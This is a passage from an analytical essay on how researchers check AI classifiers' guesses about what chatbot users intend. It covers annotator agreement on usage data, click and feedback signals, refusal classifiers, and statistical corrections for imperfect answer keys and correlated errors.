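To protect users' privacy, none of Chatterji and colleagues read the messages they were studying, so they couldn't check the model's labels on them. Instead, they compared the model with human annotators on conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who had agreed to share their chats with another chatbot. They report that the model's guesses "correlate highly with human guesses from the same prompt". According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's blog post about the study, the check covered only 149 conversations, and the annotators agreed moderately with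 one another on a conversation's topic (a kappa of 0.46).

WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. A separate work with the same title, *How people use ChatGPT*, estimates that WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. Requests for code are probably easy to classify as "doing", so a classifier could do well on WildChat but worse on the personal messages common on ChatGPT.

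Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested the same three categories on more typical material. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. One researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.55. The model did well on asking (an F1 of 0.84) and doing (0.77). It found 78% of the conversations that the researcher had labelled as expressing, but the researcher had given that label to only 35% of the conversations the model called expressing. Most of these conversations combined a disclosure with a request, as when someone describes their symptoms and fears and then asks about a medicine.

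Errors like these can distort the totals. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that expressing grew to at least about a fifth of conversations in every country, but treat this as an upper bound. If the model's error rates were the same throughout, a measured share of 20% would correspond to about 9% by the researcher's standard (0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified whole conversations rather than single messages, so the same correction may not apply to OpenAI's 11%.

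Both checks compared the model's labels with another reader's, and no user was asked what they had wanted. The blog post gives the example of a user who writes, "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" The classifier labeled this "asking", but the blogger thinks it is "doing" because the user wants a better email. The message could have come from a student learning to write formal emails, who might want only advice, or from someone in a hurry, who might want text to paste, and adding more annotators would not settle which.

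Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that "we never directly observe the ground truth" about intentions, and describe the labels as the best guesses a human would make. OpenAI likewise calls them "inferred behavioral categories, not self-reported attributes" in its guide to a later release of the data. The company still publishes them, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026. Individual mistakes matter more when an assistant has to decide whether to explain an email's faults or rewrite it than when describing overall use, where they roughly cancel out if about as many askers are labeled as doers as the reverse.

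*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) compared how a model and human readers labeled the purpose of 1,600 first sessions on another chatbot platform. The labels matched in 83.9% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved opening messages that were short, ambiguous or had several purposes. The users who wrote those messages could have told the researchers much more about what they wanted than another reader could.

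A chatbot company could borrow Bing's approach by asking a small random sample of users what they had hoped to get from a conversation as soon as it ends. It could then choose the classifier that best matched their answers and use it on everyone else's messages. People who donate their chat histories could answer the same question about their latest conversations.

### Clicks, rewordings and thumbs

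Companies can also record how users react to what they get, without asking them anything. Verberne and colleagues suggest counting which kinds of result people click after a given query. If most people who search for "photosynthesis" click on pictures, the search engine should show pictures. These clicks show what people who type that word usually want, which may not be what the next person wants. The method also needs many clicks, so it doesn't work for rare queries.

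Clicks depend on what is on the page, so a user who wants an animation of photosynthesis can't click on one if the search engine doesn't offer it. A user who leaves without clicking may have given up or may have read the answer in the summary of a result.

A reworded request can reveal more about what the user wanted. Someone who searches for "Lisbon flights" and then for "Lisbon flights Easter weekend" probably had Easter in mind from the start. But the results of the first search may have given them the idea.

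A chatbot user's next message may also show whether they liked the answer. Chatterji and colleagues had a model look for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in it. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, such as chitchat and personal reflection, but only 1.7 for images and other media. Someone who receives a picture and writes "make the sky darker" may be disappointed, or may have planned to build the picture up in stages. According to the blog post, human annotators agreed on these labels barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.13).

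Judging whether a conversation succeeded usually requires knowing what the user wanted. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether 300 WildChat conversations had completed the user's task, skipping some that were not in English. They agreed on 62% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.25. Many disagreements were about conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. Success labels can't replace a record of the user's goal, because annotators have to assume a goal to produce them.

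A thumbs-up, like accepting an offer from the desktop assistant Coco, shows that the user welcomed the help, but not that the system guessed the user's goal correctly. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's evaluations of language models reflect their own expectations more than the models' performance.

Users who don't give feedback can matter more than those who do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users rate an answer and 90 of them approve. The approval rate among raters is 90%, but the rate among all 1,000 could be from 9% to 99%, depending on what the other 900 thought. Using a classifier to grade answers from the user's next message leaves a similar gap, because people who leave after the first answer don't send one.

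Other people are missing because of how researchers choose the data. OpenAI's sample of classified messages leaves out business accounts, people who opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who say they are under 18, and anyone who wasn't logged in. It also leaves out deleted conversations and banned accounts. Someone who deletes a conversation about an illness or a divorce may have had quite different intentions from the people whose messages remain.

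### Requests that look harmful

Chatbot companies probably ban some of the users whose purposes their safety teams would most like to understand. The companies use classifiers to decide which requests to refuse, and the training labels usually record how a request reads or which policy it breaks. A classifier can reproduce those labels perfectly without any information about the user's purpose.

Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas, and 998 want to avoid an accident while two want to hurt someone. If we count an answer as a judgement that the user is harmless and a refusal as a judgement that they are not, the scores depend on the company's policy.

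| Policy | What the classifier does | Accuracy against the policy | Accuracy about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the question | Answers all 1,000 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Forbid the question | Refuses all 1,000 | 100% | 0.2% |

Reading the text more skillfully would not help, because the text is the same in every case. Earlier messages might help if one user has mentioned a toddler and another a flatmate they hate. But someone planning a poisoning can pretend to have a toddler, and a novelist with no such plan may describe a poisoning in detail.

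Policy labels are still the right standard for some decisions. If instructions are dangerous enough, a company may want to refuse everyone who asks for them, including honest students. In that case, it only needs to know whether the classifier recognises the instructions. The classifier's score still doesn't measure the share of malicious users caught, and a refusal doesn't show that the user meant harm.

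To count the people a chatbot wrongly refuses, a company needs separate evidence of what they wanted. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are little help, since a refusal to discuss poisons annoys both would-be poisoners and worried parents. If the company asked people what they wanted after a refusal, many would answer truthfully, but it would have no way to identify the lies. Company logs may also lose the most serious cases, such as an innocent user whose account the company closed by mistake.

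Assigning users a goal avoids some of these problems. An evaluator could give parents, nurses and chemistry teachers harmless tasks from their own lives and have them question the chatbot in their own words. Every refusal would then be a mistake about the user's purpose, even if it followed the policy exactly, and the evaluator could compare refusal rates across the groups. The method works less well for dangerous users. People hired to play poisoners can show whether the chatbot would give them the information, but they don't want to poison anyone and may not phrase their questions as a real poisoner would.

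## Calculating with standards that are themselves partly wrong

Any answer key for real people's intentions contains some errors. If evaluators know roughly how often a key is wrong, they can often work out how its errors affect a score. The calculation is easy when the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, but it gives badly wrong results when the AI and the key share mistakes.

### Correcting a score for a faulty key

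Suppose an AI judges whether each of many people intends to travel. It is right with probability a, and the key is right with probability k. On a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer matches the key when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong, the expected score is

s = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

An AI that is right about 90% of people, graded with a key that is right about 85%, scores 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Even a perfect AI would score only 0.85. Solving the equation for a gives the correction:

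a = (s + k − 1) / (2k − 1)

Here that is 0.63 / 0.70, which recovers the 0.90. The key's errors also multiply the gap between two AIs' scores by 2k − 1, so a true gap of ten points appears as seven, but the AIs stay in the same order.

Many standards err more in one direction than the other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 correction by Rogan and Gladen to cases where a language model marks answers as correct or incorrect. If the judge accepts a share q of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones, and accepts a share p overall, the true share of correct answers is

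(p − f) / (q − f)

The same formula applies to people rating an AI's statements about them. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants accepted 76% of the statements. If they accepted 95% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, about 65% of the statements were true. If they accepted 60% of the false ones and still 95% of the true ones, about 46% were true. Nobody has measured how readily these participants accept false statements, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

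If the estimate of the key's accuracy is imprecise, the corrected score will be too. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 entries in the first key and finds 85 right. The key's real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%, which would put the AI's corrected accuracy anywhere from 100% down to 83%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance. With a key that is right 55% of the time, the formula divides by 0.10, so one point of sampling error in the score becomes ten points in the corrected accuracy.

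Checking those 100 entries also requires knowing the right answers. Lee and colleagues treat human judgements as correct, which is reasonable for sums but not for other people's intentions. Researchers could instead use tasks with assigned goals to estimate how accurate self-reports are, provided people report an assigned goal about as accurately as one they chose themselves.

### An AI that copies the key's mistakes

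Now suppose a second AI disagrees with the key on 5% of people. These are made up of 4% for whom the key is right and 1% for whom it is wrong. The table compares the two AIs on 1,000 people.

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right, where the key is right (850 people) | 765 | 810 |
| Right, where the key is wrong (150 people) | 135 | 10 |
| Really right | 900 (90%) | 820 (82%) |
| Matches the key | 780 (78%) | 950 (95%) |

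The second AI scores 17 points higher but is right about 80 fewer people. Applying the correction to its score gives 0.80 / 0.70, or 114%, which is impossible, so its errors can't be independent of the key's. Any AI that scores clearly above the key's accuracy must share some of the key's errors, though a lower score does not prove independence.

If j is the share of people about whom the AI and the key are both wrong, then whether or not the errors are independent,

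s = a + k − 1 + 2j

Each percentage point of shared error therefore adds two points to the score of an AI with a given accuracy. An evaluator who knows k but not j can only calculate a range for the AI's true accuracy. The first AI, which scored 78%, could have a true accuracy anywhere from 63% to 93%, and the second, which scored 95%, anywhere from 80% to 90%. Because the ranges overlap, the evaluator cannot tell from these scores alone which AI is more accurate.

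Better evidence about some of the people could show which AI is more accurate. When two AIs disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate AI is the one that is right in more of the disagreements. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 244 of the 1,000 people, and the first is right about 162 of those. Careful interviews with a random 100 of the 244 would probably show that the ranking was wrong.

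An AI trained on annotators' labels can learn their habits, such as labelling every "thanks a lot" as sarcastic, though it cannot learn to predict their random slips. If the same kind of annotators also produced the test labels, the AI scores higher by reproducing those habits. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found this in image classifiers. It estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Larger models reproduced the systematic errors more than smaller ones did, and were less accurate on the mislabelled images once people had corrected the labels.

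AIs and annotators can share errors even without common training data, because the same cases are hard for both. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models and three trained coders label texts from 14 political science papers. The models disagreed with the coders mainly on texts where the coders also disagreed with each other. Suppose the first AI and its key are both always right about half of the people, but for the other half the AI is right 80% of the time and the key 70%. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 85%, and neither copies the other. But the AI now scores 81% against the key, and the correction estimates its accuracy at 94%, which is too high.

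*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write code that runs within set limits of time and memory, counters that a wrong label lowers every model's score, so its effect mostly cancels out when we compare models. That holds if the models are about equally likely to repeat the answer key's errors, which is a poor assumption when one model was trained on labels from the same source as the key and the other was not.

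### Noisy ratings and the highest possible correlation

For numerical ratings, the usual correction comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. Random noise in either set of ratings weakens the correlation between them, so he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose an AI's estimates of how much people want to travel correlate at 0.40 with the people's own ratings. If these ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the AI gives the same estimates every time, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. Even for a perfect AI, the expected correlation with these ratings would be only 0.80.

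Evaluators often use agreement between people as the upper limit instead, but that limit is lower. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes how well a typical rater matches the other raters from how well an ideal model would match their average. Suppose six people rate the same recordings, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. One person's ratings would correlate at about 0.45 with the average of the other five. An AI that perfectly predicted the average rating among people like these would correlate at about 0.85 with the average of all six. An AI that reached 0.60 would therefore do better than a typical rater but still have a lot of room to improve.

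The correction removes only random noise. If all six raters mistake nervousness for excitement, adding more raters who do the same makes the average more precise without fixing the mistake, and the corrected correlation measures how well the AI predicts that mistake.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it seems unfair to expect an AI to match every answer. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched 68.85% of the participants' first answers, and the participants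 matched 81.25% of their own first answers the second time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives what Park and colleagues call a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.33, so a score of 0.85 does not mean the model is 85% of the way to perfect. A model given only each person's age, gender, race and politics reached 0.71, so the interviews added 0.14.

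Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose someone gives their real opinion on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and, at random, gives the opposite answer the other 10%. Their answers on two occasions match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An AI that always knew their real opinion would match 90% of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82 = 1.10.

In a later version of the study, with Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues note that accuracy has no equivalent of Spearman's correction, so they report raw accuracy alongside people's consistency. On 150 of the questions, the model matched 69.4% of people's answers when it had their interviews, and 72.8% when it also had their other survey answers. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers. Although the model was often wrong about people, it was much more consistent than they were. When the researchers ran the interview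 version twice for 200 people, it gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the people themselves.

The later version also shows that a correction cannot make up for measuring the wrong thing. The original study reported a normalised correlation of 0.66 for games in which participants divided real money. That figure compared each person's choices across five games, so a model could score well just by knowing which games lead people to give more. Within each game, the correlation between the newer model's predictions of who would give more and people's actual choices averaged only 0.11, or 0.19 after correction.

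Other researchers have adopted the two-wave design. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, repeats some of its experiments to measure how consistently people answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations built from this dataset are 71.7% accurate on individual answers, about 88% of the human benchmark, but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

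Consistency cannot reveal a lasting false belief that people hold about themselves. Suppose an advertisement led 40 of 100 people to look at flights to Lisbon, but none of them realises it. All 100 say no when asked whether an advertisement influenced them, and say no again two weeks later, so their consistency is 100%. An AI that answers "no" for everyone gets a normalised accuracy of 1.0 and is wrong about 40 people, while one that correctly identifies the 40 gets 0.60. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings would probably have denied it again two weeks later. Normalised accuracy is a reasonable measure of how well an AI predicts what people will say about themselves, but it does not measure whether they are right.

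### Estimating the truth from several flawed sources

With several sources, an evaluator can sometimes estimate how accurate each one is without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a method for doing this with medical records, where observers may record a patient's answers differently. The method can start by treating the majority answer as provisionally true and estimating each observer's error rates against it. It then re-estimates the probable truth, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

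A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose each source is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases and better than guessing, and let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If sources 1 and 2 agree in a share A₁₂ of cases and their errors are independent, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂

Write g₁₂ for the left-hand side. Three sources give three such equations, and solving them gives

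c₁ = √(g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃)

Suppose self-reports are right 85% of the time, annotators 75% and later behaviour 80%. The self-reports then agree with the annotators in 67.5% of cases and with behaviour in 71%, and the annotators agree with behaviour in 65%. The formula recovers all three accuracies from these three agreement rates alone.

Now suppose the cues that mislead the annotators also lead some people to misread their own intentions, as Carruthers's theory predicts. Self-reports and annotators are each as accurate as before, but they now agree in 80% of cases.

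| Source | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 85% | 85% | 96% |
| Annotators | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| Behaviour | 80% | 80% | 73% |

The method counts the shared errors as evidence of accuracy, and it rates behaviour as less accurate when it differs from them. Collecting more cases would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

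Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't necessarily help either. Language models used as judges, for example, often share training data and weaknesses. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that even when every judge is better than chance, a rule that treats the judges as independent can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong, however many judges are added. In an example with three judges, such a rule assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge.

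Their remedy is to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together and adjust for this when combining the votes. This did better than the older methods on three real datasets, but it relies on a model of how the judges' errors are related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any relationship between the errors, and finds that the votes then establish only a range of possible answers.

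Two sources can be enough if the evaluator has two groups of people, as the statisticians Hui and Walter showed for medical tests. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists their assumptions: the condition is more common in one group than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' errors are independent. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three separate figures, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: the condition's prevalence in each group and two error rates for each test. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) groups, so three tests need only one.

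An evaluator might apply this to self-reports and bookings from two groups of people who looked at flights, only one of which had already asked for leave. The groups would probably differ in how many people intended to travel, as the method requires. But they could also differ in how often a real intention leads to a booking, since people who have arranged leave face one less obstacle. The second assumption would then fail. It would also fail for comparisons between rich and poor users, because poverty seems to make it harder for people to act on their intentions.

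Researchers who study animal disease have to decide which tests could share errors. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluates four tests on sheep and goats, and allows for related errors between two blood tests because both measure the same biological process. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* adds that tests can also be related because they all miss mild cases. Weak intentions may be the equivalent of mild cases. Someone who half intends to go to Lisbon may not mention it, show it to annotators or act on it, and all three sources would then miss the intention.

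Self-reports, annotators and behaviour may also be recording different things. Veterinary researchers mostly avoid this problem because an animal is either infected or not. If an evaluator combines a writer's self-report with five annotators' labels of the same message, the "truth" that best explains the six answers may be how the message reads. A writer who meant something else will then appear to be an unreliable source.

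### Several traits and several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a way to examine whether different methods measure the same thing. They describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. An evaluator measures several traits by several methods, calculates every correlation and makes four comparisons:

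1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in a similar pattern whichever methods the evaluator uses.

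The third comparison is the hardest to pass. Suppose annotators rate how much people want to travel and how much they want to save money. If the annotators' two ratings correlate at 0.60 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.20 with people's own ratings of the same desire, the annotators are probably recording a general impression of each person. An evaluator who measured only the desire to travel would find the 0.20 but not the 0.60, which is more revealing.

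Campbell and Fiske reanalysed ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits. The ratings came from the trainees themselves, from three teammates who had lived with each trainee for six days, and from assessment staff. The table shows four of the traits.

| Trait | Self and teammates | Self and staff | Teammates and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Talkative | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
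| Unshakable poise | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Self-centred | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The trainees and their teammates agreed fairly well about visible traits such as talkativeness, but not at all about who was self-centred. The correlations can't show whether the trainees or the teammates were mistaken. The correlations in the last two columns are also less informative than they look, because the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own. In an earlier study of leadership, officers and their subordinates rated the officers on 11 kinds of behaviour, and none of the 11 passed the third comparison.

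Campbell and Fiske accept that methods are rarely fully independent, and expect the comparisons to provide only relative evidence of validity. If two methods share a bias that affects every trait, such as a tendency to rate people favourably, the correlations between different traits also rise, so the evaluator can see the bias. A shared error about one trait is much harder to detect. If an evening of beach photographs convinces both the annotators and the person that a trip is planned, only the correlation between their ratings of the desire to travel rises, as it would if the agreement were real. Detecting this error would require a method that doesn't rely on the same cue, such as checking whether the person has asked for leave.
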